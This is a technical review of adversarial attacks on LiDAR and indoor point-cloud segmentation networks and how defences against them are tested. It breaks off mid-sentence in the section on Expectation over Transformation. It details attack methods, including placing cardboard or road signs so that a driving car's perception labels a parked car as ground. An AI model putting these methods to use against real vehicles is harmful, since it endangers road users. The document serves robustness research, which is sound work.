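# Defending 3D Point-Cloud Segmentation Against Adversarial Samples

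## Point-cloud segmentation and adversarial samples

A point cloud is a set of points in three-dimensional space that trace the surfaces of a room, a street or a single object. Semantic segmentation gives each point a class label, such as road, car, wall or pedestrian. Vehicles and robots use these labels to plan paths and brake for obstacles. An adversarial sample is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually only slightly, to make the network give wrong labels. A defence is any change to the network, its training or its input that keeps the labels correct despite such changes. Research on adversarial samples began with photographs, moved on to point clouds of single objects, and only later reached the whole scenes in which cars and robots operate.

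### From scanner to labels

Most outdoor point clouds come from LiDAR (light detection and ranging). The sensor sends out laser light in a known direction and uses the reflection to measure the distance to the surface, which gives the position of one point. Sensors on cars do this with a stack of beams (64 in the Velodyne HDL-64E) while turning through a full circle. The sensor also records the strength of each reflection, called its intensity. Indoor scanners usually photograph the room as well as measure depth, so their points also have colours. Outdoor points can also have colours if software overlays camera images on the LiDAR points.

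In *On Adversarial Robustness of Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) write a point cloud as X = {x₁, …, x_N}, where each xᵢ combines a point's coordinates pᵢ with its features cᵢ, such as three colour values. A segmentation network F maps X to a list of labels, one per point. For each point, it computes one score per class, called a logit, and assigns the label of the highest-scoring class.

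An ordinary image network requires pixels arranged in a grid, so it cannot process a point cloud directly. The points have no inherent order, and shuffling the list must not change any point's label. Their density is also uneven. A wall two metres from the sensor may collect thousands of points, and a distant pedestrian only a few dozen. Point-cloud networks differ mainly in how they handle these problems.

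### Network families

PointNet, the pioneer among networks that work directly on raw points, runs the same small network h on every point and then takes the maximum of each output feature over all of them:

f(x₁, …, x_N) = γ(maxᵢ h(xᵢ))

Here γ is a second small network. The maximum does not depend on the order of the points, but taking a single maximum over the whole scene discards local shape. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) therefore applies the operation to small neighbourhoods. A sampling layer picks some points as centres, a grouping layer gathers the points within a fixed radius of each centre, and a miniature PointNet turns each group into one feature vector. The network then repeats this on the centres, so that each level has fewer points and covers larger regions. Classification needs only one vector for the whole object, but segmentation needs features for every original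 point. To recover them, PointNet++ gives each dropped point a weighted average of the features of its three nearest retained neighbours, joined to the features it computed at that level before dropping the point.

Choosing the centres takes little computation for an object of 1,024 points but a great deal for a street. PointNet++ uses farthest-point sampling, which picks each new centre as far as possible from those already chosen. This covers the scene evenly, but the computation grows with the square of the number of points. In *RandLA-Net*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured up to 200 seconds for a cloud of a million points on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.004 seconds for picking points at random. Some sampling is necessary because the features of every point at every layer would not fit in the processor's memory. Keeping a quarter of the points at each of five steps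 reduces a million to about a thousand.

RandLA-Net therefore samples points at random. This can remove the few points that fell on a thin pole, and most of the network's design compensates for such losses. Before each round of sampling, the network finds each point's 16 nearest neighbours, encodes their relative positions and distances, and sums their features using learned weights. It does this twice in a row, so up to 16² = 256 points can influence the features of one. If sampling then removes most of a pole's points, the features of the remaining points still contain information about the pole.

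Graph-based networks treat each point as a vertex and draw edges to its nearest neighbours. *DeepGCNs* (Li, Müller and colleagues, 2019) presents ResGCN-28, whose first layer finds neighbours by their positions in space. Every later layer finds them again using the learned features, so two chair legs on opposite sides of a room can end up connected. Each layer also adds its input to its output. These residual connections made it possible to train 28 layers, where most earlier graph networks had stopped at three or four.

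Voxel-based networks divide space into small cells called voxels and run three-dimensional convolutions over the cells that contain points. Cylinder3D, from *Cylindrical and Asymmetrical 3D Convolution Networks* (2020), divides space by radius, angle and height around the sensor, so cells are larger farther away, where LiDAR points are sparser. *Point-to-Voxel Knowledge Distillation for LiDAR Semantic Segmentation* (2022) describes the steps. The network computes features for each point, takes the maximum within each cell, convolves over the cells, and then refines the result point by point. The refinement matters because a cell on the boundary between a kerb and a tyre contains points of both classes but is trained with only the majority label.

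Range-view networks project the scan onto a flat image. For a point at distance r = √(x² + y² + z²), the horizontal angle of the laser ray gives the column, u = ½ · (1 − arctan(y, x)/π) · w in an image w pixels wide. The elevation angle arcsin(z/r) gives the row, and the pixel holds the distance. The network then processes the image with standard convolutions, which is fast. *RangeNet++* (Milioto, Vizzo and colleagues) uses this method for vehicles, as does *LENet* (Jiao, Ding and colleagues, 2023), whose network has 4.7 million parameters and labels 26 scans per second. The projection causes some distortion. *Rethinking Range View Representation for LiDAR Segmentation* (2023) lists pixels on which several points land, pixels that stay empty, and warped shapes. RangeNet++ and LENet both add a nearest-neighbour step at the end to carry labels from pixels back to points.

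The evidence on robustness mostly concerns older segmentation networks. Xu and colleagues attacked PointNet++, ResGCN-28 and RandLA-Net, and the range-view work discussed below uses networks from 2023 or earlier. Newer designs include *NUC-Net* (2025), which builds on a modified Cylinder3D with cells of non-uniform size, and *RaSFNet* (2026), which belongs to a line of fusion networks that combine several representations of one scan.

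### Datasets and measures

Five datasets recur in this literature:

- S3DIS holds indoor scans of six areas in three buildings, with 13 classes. Xu and colleagues used it in clouds of 4,096 points.
- Semantic3D consists of 30 outdoor clouds from survey-grade laser scanners and cameras, with 8 classes and over 100 million points per cloud.
- SemanticKITTI is a driving dataset for which Behley, Garbade and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticKITTI*, labelled every scan of an existing set of street recordings from a 64-beam LiDAR. Its single-scan benchmark has 19 classes.
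- SemanticPOSS comes from a 40-beam LiDAR on a university campus and has many moving people and vehicles.
- ShapeNet-Part contains single objects, such as chairs and aeroplanes, and its labels name their parts (seat, leg, wing).

The simplest measure of success is accuracy, the number of correctly labelled points divided by the number of all points. Its weakness is that large surfaces dominate it. Intersection over union (IoU) looks at one class at a time:

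IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

For each class, TP (true positives) counts the points of that class that the network labels correctly, FP (false positives) counts the points of other classes that it assigns to that class, and FN (false negatives) counts the points of that class that it misses. The mean IoU over all classes is the mIoU, which Xu and colleagues write as aIoU.

If a scene has 90 road points and 10 pedestrian points, and a network labels all 100 as road, its accuracy is 90%. The IoU for road is 90/(90 + 10 + 0), also 90%. The IoU for pedestrians is 0/(0 + 0 + 10) = 0 because none of the pedestrian points is labeled correctly, so the mIoU is 45%. The network misses the pedestrian entirely, which mIoU reflects much more strongly than accuracy does.

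Real networks show the same pattern in milder form. Jiao and colleagues report that LENet achieves an mIoU of 64.5% on SemanticKITTI. Its IoU is 91.8% for road and 93.9% for car but 66.6% for person and 36.0% for motorcyclist, so the classes with the least accuracy to lose include the people most exposed to a collision.

Scores from different papers also need care because papers average them differently. The published mIoU of ResGCN-28 on S3DIS is 60.0%. In the degradation tests of Xu and colleagues, the same network starts from about 79.7% before any attack, probably because they averaged over individual clouds and attacked only clouds on which accuracy exceeded 30%. Drops reported in different papers can therefore be compared only if they start from the same kind of baseline.

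### Adversarial samples and projected gradient descent

An attacker picks a set T of points and adds a change rᵢ to each, which turns the cloud X into X′. The change may affect the points' coordinates, their features, or both. X′ is an adversarial sample if the network gives the points in T wrong labels. The attacker also wants to keep the total change R small, and usually does this by requiring D(R) ≤ ε, where D measures the size of the change and ε is the perturbation budget.

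The choice of D matters because an ε of 3 under one measure is not comparable to an ε of 3 under another. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, the ℓ₂ norm is the Euclidean length of all the changes, and ℓ₀ counts how many points the attacker changed. Xu and colleagues used ℓ₂ for colours and ℓ₀ for coordinates, because colour channels have a fixed range while the range of coordinates varies from cloud to cloud. Papers do not always use the names of these norms in the same way. *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) describes its limit on range images as an ℓ₂ constraint, but its formula caps every pixel separately, which most of the literature would call an ℓ∞ budget.

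Small changes to a point cloud can fool these networks because an attacker can compute which direction of change does the most damage. A much larger random change can do far less. Qi and colleagues trained PointNet++ with random points missing, and its performance on single objects then fell by less than 1% when they cut the test clouds from 1,024 points to 256.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to do that. The attacker computes the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the input, that is, how much the error would grow if each input number went up slightly. They take a small step in the direction that raises the loss, cut the result back to the budget, and repeat. With an ℓ∞ budget the update from step t to step t + 1 is

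xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(F(xₜ), y)))

where L is the loss, y the true labels, α the step size, and clip returns every number to the interval from x₀ − ε to x₀ + ε around the clean input x₀. Suppose a colour value is 0.50, the budget 0.05 and the step 0.02. Two steps upward give 0.52 and 0.54. A third would give 0.56, and clipping pulls it back to 0.55.

Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the network. In a white-box attack, they know its structure and parameters and can compute gradients, which PGD requires. In a black-box attack, they lack that access, but they can send inputs and observe the outputs, or build the sample against their own network and hope it transfers to the target. Square Attack, a black-box method, changes random square patches of the input and keeps the changes that make the output worse.

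*LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026), which presents a testing toolkit for LiDAR networks, reports a black-box attack that did more damage than a white-box one. On LENet, with SemanticKITTI scans and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, PGD lowered the mIoU from 64.7% to 38.3%, while Square Attack, with 1,000 queries and no gradients, lowered it to 19.5%. White-box attackers should do at least as well as black-box ones, since they can always ignore the gradients. The likely cause of the discrepancy is the PGD step size. The attack starts from the clean scan and takes 40 steps of ε/40 each, so a pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if all 40 gradients there have the same sign, and the clipping never has any effect. The 38.3% therefore reflects this particular run of PGD more than how much LENet can withstand.

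PGD is a bounded attack: the attacker fixes ε first and then does as much harm as possible inside it. An unbounded attack turns the problem around and looks for the smallest change that achieves a given harm. Xu and colleagues adapted one from Carlini and Wagner's attack on image classifiers. It minimises

D(R) + λ₁ · L_adv + λ₂ · S

where L_adv, in the version that aims at chosen labels, stays positive until the wanted label has the highest score at every attacked point. S penalises large differences between neighbouring points, so that the altered cloud stays smooth, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the two terms. "Unbounded" only means that there is no hard cap, since the term D(R) still pulls the change towards zero. The optimiser can spend more on a stubborn scene, however, and Xu and colleagues gave it up to 1,000 steps against 50 for the bounded attack. Its results mean little unless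 the size of the final change appears next to them.

### Two goals for the attacker

The first attack goal, which Xu and colleagues call performance degradation, is to make the model mislabel points across the whole scene. Any wrong label counts, and they consider the attack on a cloud fully successful once accuracy falls to the level of random guessing, which is 1/13 (about 7.7%) on S3DIS and 1/8 (12.5%) on Semantic3D. Accuracy and mIoU over the scene measure this harm well enough.

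The second goal, object hiding, is to give the points of one object a particular wrong label, so that a blackboard becomes part of the wall or a car becomes vegetation. The attacker tries to leave all other labels unchanged, because widespread errors are easier to notice than one missing car. Such an attack has little effect on scene-wide measures. With 19 classes, wiping out one class entirely lowers mIoU by at most 100/19, or about 5.3, points through that class's own score, and hiding a single pedestrian among many lowers it by less. Xu and colleagues therefore report the share of attacked points that received the intended label (the point success rate), together with accuracy on the points outside the object. A defence that restores most of the mIoU after a degradation attack may still leave a pedestrian hidden, so it needs testing against both goals.

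### Why segmentation differs from classification

Most early attacks and defences for point clouds dealt with classifiers, which give one label to a whole object. The attacker has to change only that label and may add or delete points to do it. In the segmentation setting of Xu and colleagues, the number of points is fixed and the attacker has thousands of labels to change, each with its own margin, so both attacks and defences can partly succeed.

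In each of the network families above, a point's label also depends on the features of the points around it, and in RandLA-Net a single block of layers draws on up to 256 of them. An attacker can therefore change a point's label by altering its neighbours, without touching the point itself. This dependence can also make attacks harder, because moving a point may change which neighbours the network gathers at the next step, and the gradient the attacker followed then no longer describes the network's behaviour. On S3DIS, Xu and colleagues found that attacks on coordinates changed over 88% of the neighbourhood points. Most of their experiments perturb colour instead, because this leaves the initial spatial neighbourhoods unchanged. They did not attempt a coordinate attack on RandLA-Net because its random sampling made it hard to tell which points to target.

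These obstacles make attacks harder but do not make the networks safe. An unbounded attack on colour reduced ResGCN-28's average accuracy from 85.9% to 6.75%, after which Xu and colleagues called on other researchers to develop new ways of hardening segmentation networks. Any such defence also has to hold against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and targets it together with the network.

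## What the attacks on segmentation networks showed

Xu and colleagues ran the broadest set of attacks on these networks. Their eight settings combined two goals (degrading a whole scene or hiding one object), two ways of controlling the size of the change (bounded or unbounded) and two parts of the input (colours or coordinates). In every setting, the attacker has white-box access and edits the point-cloud data directly. They attacked publicly available, pre-trained copies of PointNet++, ResGCN-28 and RandLA-Net, using indoor scenes from one part of S3DIS. Only RandLA-Net was also tested on outdoor scenes from Semantic3D, because the other two networks cannot process clouds of that size.

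### Colour and coordinates

Xu and colleagues compared colour and coordinate attacks on ResGCN-28 to find out which part of the input was easier to attack. They measured the size of each attack by how many of the 4,096 points it changed. At each step, the attack restored the 100 points that mattered least to the result, so that it concentrated on the points that mattered most.

The unbounded attack on colour changed 1,635 points on average and reduced accuracy to 9.0%. The same attack on coordinates changed 4,065 points, nearly the whole cloud, and reduced accuracy to 27.6%. The gap was smaller for the bounded attack, which reduced accuracy to 12.1% by changing the colour of 1,130 points and to 16.5% by moving 2,994 points. Changing both colour and coordinates did not help the attacker, and with the bounded attack it left accuracy at 31.1%, higher than either change alone.

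Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the network gathers neighbours. They argue that moving points changes the neighbour lists, so the gradient is no longer a good guide, while changing colours leaves the first set of lists unchanged. This can only be part of the explanation, because the later layers of ResGCN-28 find neighbours by learned features, which also depend on colour.

Coordinates are still vulnerable despite this result. An accuracy of 16.5% is still a failure, and the attack did not predict how the neighbour lists would change, so a better one might do more damage. The number of changed points also does not measure how far each point moved. Colour attacks only matter for networks that use colour, so they do not apply to networks trained on SemanticKITTI scans, which contain coordinates and intensity but no colour.

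### Degrading a whole scene

Xu and colleagues used colour for all their remaining experiments. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on S3DIS. The random noise had the same ℓ₂ size as the unbounded attack.

| Network | Before attack | Random noise | Bounded attack | Unbounded attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 82.65 | 77.26 | 19.11 | 7.86 |
| ResGCN-28 | 85.90 | 82.36 | 42.16 | 6.75 |
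| RandLA-Net | about 84.2 | 78.01 | 59.60 | 7.45 |

The unbounded attack reduced all three networks to about the level of random guessing (7.7%), while noise of the same size lowered their scores by 3.5 to 6.2 points. Under the attack, mIoU fell from 70.7% to 8.9% for PointNet++, from 79.7% to 3.5% for ResGCN-28, and from 51.4% to 3.0% for RandLA-Net.

Xu and colleagues give RandLA-Net a starting accuracy of 87.2% in their discussion, but the drops they list imply about 84.2%. For PointNet++ and ResGCN-28, the starting accuracies equal the published scores, but the starting mIoUs are far above the published ones. The real starting accuracy on the attacked clouds was therefore probably higher than the table shows, and the drops somewhat larger.

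The bounded attack looks much weaker than the unbounded attack on ResGCN-28 and RandLA-Net, probably because its search is much shorter. Its budget is not the reason, since on ResGCN-28 it made larger changes than the unbounded attack (6.51 against 4.30 in ℓ₂ distance) and still did less damage. On the most resistant cloud, the bounded attack left ResGCN-28 with an accuracy of 99.85%, whereas the unbounded attack left no cloud above 18.34%. The longer search takes up to about 200 seconds per cloud, against 15 for the shorter one, but an attacker who prepares the sample in advance can wait that long.

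It is less clear how visible the changes are. If 4.30 is the Euclidean length of all the colour changes in a cloud of 4,096 points, each colour value changed by roughly 10 levels out of 255. The 18.27 for PointNet++ would then mean about 42 levels, which a person would notice. But Xu and colleagues' distance formula leaves out the square root. If their reported distances do too, the changes are only about 5 and 10 levels.

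The outdoor results were similar. On Semantic3D, the unbounded attack cut RandLA-Net's average accuracy from 98.25% to 16.00% and its mIoU from 63.26% to 7.70%. Results varied widely between clouds, with accuracy falling to zero on the easiest to attack and staying at 90.82% on the hardest. Random noise of the same size lowered average accuracy to 79.30% and mIoU to 37.22%. This 19-point loss in accuracy does not fit Xu and colleagues' conclusion that segmentation networks withstand random noise. Their conclusion holds only for their indoor scenes.

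An attacker without access to the target network can still lower its accuracy with samples made for another network. Xu and colleagues took 400 samples that had reduced one copy of PointNet++ to 7.24% accuracy and tested them on a second copy, which they had trained themselves. The second copy scored 34.35%. PointNet++ scored 39.01% on samples made for ResGCN-28, which had to be converted because the two networks scale coordinates differently. Xu and colleagues did not report how the second network in each test scored on clean versions of the same clouds, so the exact loss is unknown, but it must be large because PointNet++ normally scores above 80%. They did not test transfer to RandLA-Net.

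### Hiding one object

For object hiding, Xu and colleagues tried to make the network label six kinds of indoor object as wall. The table shows the percentage of attacked points labelled as wall, first for the unbounded attack and then for the bounded one.

| Object | PointNet++ | ResGCN-28 | RandLA-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 93.9 / 81.1 | 95.4 / 65.8 | 95.1 / 82.4 |
| Door | 93.1 / 42.9 | 94.7 / 26.3 | 95.2 / 83.1 |
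| Bookcase | 93.3 / 42.2 | 90.5 / 7.4 | 95.1 / 91.9 |
| Board | 93.2 / 70.6 | 96.1 / 26.2 | 94.3 / 94.0 |
| Table | 37.7 / 3.8 | 66.4 / 1.2 | 83.1 / 81.0 |
| Chair | 17.6 / 1.0 | 51.6 / 0.9 | 86.0 / 83.6 |

Tables and chairs were much harder to disguise as wall than windows and boards were, at least on PointNet++ and ResGCN-28. Xu and colleagues suspect that their more complex shapes protect them. The choice of wall as the only target class may also explain the difference. Windows, doors and boards are flat and sit in or against a wall, so their coordinates already resemble a wall's and colour is much of what distinguishes them. A chair isn't shaped like a wall, whatever its colour. The experiment doesn't show whether chairs would be equally hard to disguise as, say, tables. Shape gave little protection on RandLA-Net, where more than 80% of table and chair points changed label under both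 attacks.

The attacks differed in how much they affected labels in the rest of the scene. RandLA-Net still labeled 83% to 88% of the points outside the object correctly after the unbounded attack, which is about its usual accuracy. PointNet++ labeled 54% of them correctly when the attack hid a window and 53% when it hid a bookcase, so these attacks also disrupted the labels in much of the room.

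The outdoor version of this attack is more worrying. Xu and colleagues attacked car points in Semantic3D, and RandLA-Net labelled 94.3% of them as high vegetation while its accuracy on the rest of the scene was 97.95%. When the target label was man-made terrain, a class that includes pavement, the attack succeeded on 85.3% of the car points, but accuracy on the rest of the scene fell to 73.0%.

Xu and colleagues tried two simple filtering defences, which restored only part of the lost accuracy. But their attacks also have practical limits. They treat one cloud at a time, whereas a vehicle processes a stream of scans, and Xu and colleagues did not reproduce any of the colour changes on a physical object.

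### Ordinary objects in real driving scenes

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, studied an attacker who cannot edit the scan but can place a few ordinary objects, such as pieces of cardboard or road signs, near the road. The laser reflects off these objects and adds small clusters of points to the scan without moving the other points. The attack depends on where the objects are placed, and their shape can be almost anything. The attacker has to scan the place beforehand with a similar sensor, and must either know the network or be able to send inputs to a copy of it and observe the labels.

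The attack aimed either to make a parked car look like ground, which could lead to a rear-end collision, or to make the road ahead look like vegetation, which could make the vehicle stop or swerve. Zhu and colleagues define the success rate as the share of target points that receive the attacker's label.

A few extra points could plausibly change the label of a car some distance away, because PointNet takes a maximum over the points in each block of the scene and attaches it to every point in that block. One new point with an unusually high value replaces the old maximum, which changes the input to the labelling step for the whole block.

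In a digital test, Zhu and colleagues added simulated clusters to scenes from SemanticKITTI and attacked five networks without access to their parameters:

| Network | Car labelled as ground | Road labelled as vegetation |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 82% | 78% |
| SqueezeSeg (range view) | 77% | 66% |
| Cylinder3D | 72% | 63% |
| PointNet++ | 69% | 60% |
| PointASNL (point-based) | 62% | 58% |

Each average covers 20 scenes of five consecutive scans. Clusters at random positions had little effect. The attack succeeded less often when the same positions had to work for a longer stretch of driving. Against PointNet, the success rate fell from 83% over five scans to 55% over 30 for hiding a car, and from 78% to 36% for changing the road.

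The physical tests used a car with a 64-beam LiDAR on its roof, and PointNet as the segmentation network. As this car approached a parked car from 20 metres away to 5 metres, PointNet labelled 97.7% of the parked car's points as ground, averaged over 70 scans. The rate stayed near 96% when the car approached from other directions or when traffic signs and a billboard replaced the cardboard, and it hardly varied with speed between 5 and 25 miles per hour. It fell to 72.3% when another vehicle drove past. The parked car disappeared completely in 44 of the 47 scans taken from more than 10 metres away, but in only 12 of the 23 taken from closer. In most of the other scans, only a few of its points were labelled correctly.

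Zhu and colleagues report a success rate of more than 90% in real driving environments, but that figure covers only one of their two attacks, hiding a parked car, and only PointNet, the most vulnerable of the five networks in the digital test. The other attack, changing the road surface, worked on 71% to 72% of the points in the physical tests. Nobody tested the objects on the road with Cylinder3D or PointASNL, so it is unknown how well the attack carries over to better networks there. The physical attack still matters more for safety than most digital attacks, because the attacker needs no access to the vehicle.

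The same attack also affected object detectors that separate foreground points from background before drawing boxes around vehicles. In ten scenes from the KITTI driving dataset, it made Frustum-PointNet miss 87% of the vehicles and the LiDAR system of Baidu's Apollo driving software miss 77%.

### The most fragile networks and classes

*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Mahima, Perera and colleagues, 2023) compared six networks on 500 scans from SemanticKITTI. PointNet and PointNet++ work on points; MinkUNet, Cylinder3D and PolarNet work on voxels; and SPVCNN combines the two. The paper tested three kinds of white-box attack. Perturbation moves existing points, injection copies the points to which the loss is most sensitive and moves the copies, and removal deletes the most sensitive points.

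Mahima and colleagues measured robustness as the mIoU under attack divided by the clean mIoU, so a score of 1 means no loss. If an attacker deletes every point of a car and the network labels everything else correctly, the ordinary mIoU does not reflect the missing car. They therefore counted each deleted point as an error. When deleted points were left out of the score, four of the six networks scored close to 1, which means that deleting scattered points barely changed the labels of the remaining points. Injected points did change the labels of the original points, which fits what Zhu and colleagues found with real objects.

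Of the six networks, Cylinder3D was the most fragile under perturbation, and Mahima and colleagues judged it the most fragile overall. PointNet was the weakest against injection and removal, and it had also been the weakest against the objects that Zhu and colleagues added. PointNet++ and MinkUNet were the most robust overall.

These rankings partly reflect how the networks were implemented. PointNet and PointNet++ rescale all coordinates before processing them, which shrinks the attacker's changes. Mahima and colleagues name this as a main reason the two networks resist perturbation.

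The transfer results cast more doubt on the rankings. When Mahima and colleagues attacked MinkUNet through its own gradients with a budget of 0.09, its robustness score was 0.398. Samples made on PointNet++ with the same budget lowered the score to 0.26. As with PGD on LENet, the direct attack cannot have found the worst perturbation, so MinkUNet's apparent robustness is at least partly due to a weak attack. One possible cause is that dividing the points into voxels is a discrete step, so the gradients carry little information about where to move a point. The attack also penalized the total change, which makes it harder to detect but limits the damage.

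Perturbation did the most harm to common classes, especially road, sidewalk and terrain, which make up the ground. Injection and removal instead did more harm to rarer classes than to common ones. Deleting a few hundred points makes little difference to a road with tens of thousands, but it can remove most of a bicycle.

The drops in IoU for the ground classes do not show that pedestrians and vehicles are safe from perturbation. The attack maximises an error summed over all points, and most points in a street scene belong to a few large classes, so it mostly increases the error on those classes. A rare class that the network already labels badly also has less IoU to lose. Mahima and colleagues note that an attack on vehicles would have to target them specifically.

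### Attacks on the range image

Mahima and colleagues did not test range-view networks, but Gkillas and colleagues compared two ways of attacking one, LENet, on SemanticPOSS in their 2025 paper on purification. Moving the points in 3D and then projecting the scan onto a range image lowered the mIoU from 0.527 to 0.444. Changing the range image directly lowered it to 0.365, a drop nearly twice as large.

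They attribute the difference to the projection, which discards much of the change a 3D attack makes to the points. The range images for SemanticPOSS have 1,800 columns for a full circle, so each column covers 0.2 degrees, or about 7 centimetres at a distance of 20 metres. A point that moves 3 centimetres sideways usually stays in the same pixel, and its distance from the sensor hardly changes, so the network receives almost the same image. If the point crosses into another pixel, it may land on a point already there, and the image keeps only one of the two.

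This does not mean that range-view networks are harder to attack from 3D. Each pixel contains the distance r of a point in direction d from the sensor, so the point's position is r·d. Adding δ to the pixel moves the point along its laser ray to (r + δ)·d. An attacker in 3D who knows about the projection can therefore move points along their rays to produce the same image as a direct attack, except where the direct attack fills empty pixels. The comparison shows that a 3D attack has to take the projection into account, and that testing a range-view defence only against attacks that ignore the projection proves little.

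The sizes of the two attacks are also unclear. Gkillas and colleagues give no budget for the 3D attack and no unit for the range-image attack's budget of 6. If the unit is metres, the changes are large.

The losses by class differ sharply from those that Mahima and colleagues found. The IoU of the ground fell only from 0.812 to 0.748, while that of people fell from 0.765 to 0.671, cars from 0.787 to 0.417, and trash bins from 0.422 to 0.016. The two papers used different networks, datasets and attacks, and any of these differences could have caused the reversal. A designer cannot assume that the classes most at risk in one system are most at risk in another.

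### Generated scans

All the digital attacks above modify a real scan. In *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026) instead generate the whole range image. They use a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic image by gradually removing the noise, here in 50 steps. The model works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and follows a label map, which gives the class of each pixel and comes from a real SemanticKITTI scan.

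For the first half of the steps, the model runs normally and lays out the scene. After each later step, the attack adds a small push to the latent z:

z ← z + s · g / ‖g‖

Here g is the gradient of a segmentation network's loss with respect to the latent, and s sets the strength of the push. The resulting scan resembles LiDAR data, but the network makes more errors on it. There is no original scan to stay close to, so no perturbation budget applies. Bouras and colleagues ran the model again from the same noise without the push. Single pixels in the two images differed by up to about 2.0, compared with about 0.12 in the largest bounded attacks they tested.

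The attack used the gradients of the range-view network CENet to generate 1,024 scans, which were tested on CENet and RangeNet++. At s = 6, the mIoU fell by 46.8% of its starting value on CENet and by 40.1% on RangeNet++, whose gradients the attack had not used. At s = 10, the losses rose to 64.2% and 58.4%, but the scans looked less realistic.

The percentage drops are relative to very low starting scores. Even without an attack, CENet had an mIoU of only 9.19% on the generated scans and RangeNet++ had 18.91%, because both networks were trained on real scans. A 46.8% drop for CENet is therefore a fall from about 9% to about 5%. The results for single classes are easier to interpret. On RangeNet++ at s = 6, the IoU fell from 68.5% to 31.3% for cars and from 66.2% to 25.0% for road.

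Bouras and colleagues argue that their diffusion attack transfers better than bounded attacks of similar strength and realism. They compare it with SegPGD, a version of PGD for segmentation. With a budget of 0.004, SegPGD did slightly more damage to CENet than the diffusion attack at s = 6, but lowered the mIoU of RangeNet++ by only 21.7%. The diffusion attack's advantage disappears at a budget of 0.016, where SegPGD lowered the mIoU by 91.6% on CENet and 60.0% on RangeNet++, more than the diffusion attack did at any strength they tested. By their own measure of realism, the SegPGD scans at this budget were also closer to real data than the diffusion attack's scans at s = 10.

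Errors are also harder to identify in generated scans. When an attacker changes a real scan by a tiny amount, a car in it is still a car, so any other label is wrong. In a generated scan, the correct labels come from the label map used to generate it. If the attack distorts a car until it no longer has the shape of one, a network that labels it as something else has not made a mistake. Bouras and colleagues measured realism over the whole set of scans and did not check whether each object still matched its label, so some of the errors they measured may not be mistakes. The attack still produces inputs that a defence designed for small perturbations does not cover.

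### Threat models compared

The attacks require very different levels of access. An attacker who edits colours or pixels has to reach the data between the sensor and the network, or find a physical way to produce the same effect, while one who places objects by the road only has to prepare them in advance. In the table, "transfer" means that the researchers also tested samples on a network other than the one they had attacked.

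| Attack | What the attacker changes | Limit | Access | Shown physically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, colour | Colours of existing points | Budget, or a penalty on ℓ₂ size | White-box, with transfer | No |
| Xu and colleagues, coordinates | Positions of existing points | Number of points moved (ℓ₀) | White-box | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | Adds a few ordinary objects to the scene | Number, size and position of the objects | White-box or black-box, with a scan of the place beforehand | Yes, against PointNet |
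| Mahima and colleagues, perturbation | Positions of existing points | ℓ∞ budget; iterative attacks also penalise total change | White-box, with transfer | No |
| Mahima and colleagues, injection and removal | Adds or deletes points | Share of points added or deleted | White-box, with transfer | No |
| Gkillas and colleagues, purification paper | Distances in the range image | Cap on each pixel | White-box | No; digital changes to scans from a real vehicle |
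| Gkillas and colleagues, LiDAR-SHIELD | Range-view input | ℓ∞ budget | White-box (PGD) or black-box (Square Attack) | No |
| Bouras and colleagues | The entire range image | None on pixels; the diffusion model keeps the scan realistic | White-box, with transfer | No |

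## How a defence has to be tested

Researchers usually test a defence by attacking the defended network and reporting the accuracy or mIoU that remains. This score is an upper bound on robustness, since a better attack might lower it further. The choice of attack alone can halve the score, as it did for LENet when Square Attack replaced PGD. Some defences make standard attacks fail without making the network more robust.

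### Gradient obfuscation

PGD fails if the attacker cannot compute a useful gradient. Many defences add a step g before the network F, such as a filter that cleans the point cloud. The loss then becomes L(F(g(x)), y), and the attacker needs a gradient through g as well. Suppose g rounds every coordinate to the nearest centimetre:

1. A point has the coordinate 2.004 metres, which g rounds to 2.00.
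2. Moving the point by a millimetre still gives 2.00. The loss does not change, so the gradient is zero.
3. PGD has no direction to follow and leaves the point where it is.
4. The network receives a nearly clean scan and labels it correctly, and the researchers report high accuracy under attack.

If the attacker moved the point to 2.008 metres, g would round it to 2.01, and the network may be just as sensitive to that change as before. The adversarial samples still exist, but PGD can no longer find them.

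*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls this effect gradient obfuscation and describes three causes. Rounding and other non-differentiable steps leave the gradient missing or wrong. Random steps make it unreliable, because the attacker computes it for one random draw and the network makes a different draw when it processes the finished sample. Very long computations, such as running a network many times on its own output, can make the gradient vanishingly small or extremely large.

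Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The team broke six of those seven completely and one partly, under the limits on the attacker that each defence's own paper had set.

Point-cloud segmentation networks can cause similar trouble even without a defence, because some sample points at random, as RandLA-Net does, and some divide points into voxels, which is a form of rounding.

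### Attacking through the defence

For non-differentiable steps, Athalye and colleagues developed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). A filter that removes small perturbations barely changes a clean input, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker runs the real filter to get z = g(x), computes the network's gradient at z, and uses it as if the filter had not been there:

∇ₓ L(F(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(F(z), y) at z = g(x)

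In the rounding example, the attacker computes the gradient at 2.00 and applies the step to the original coordinate. A step of 4 millimetres moves the point from 2.004 to 2.008, which g rounds to 2.01, so the attack can continue. If g changes the input a lot, the attacker can replace it with any differentiable function that behaves similarly, but only when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in the forward pass as well worked far less well or not at all. Because the gradients are approximate, the attack often needs more steps.

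For random steps, the remedy is to average the gradient over many draws, a method known as Expectation over Transformation (EOT). If t is the random step and E the average over its possible outcomes, then

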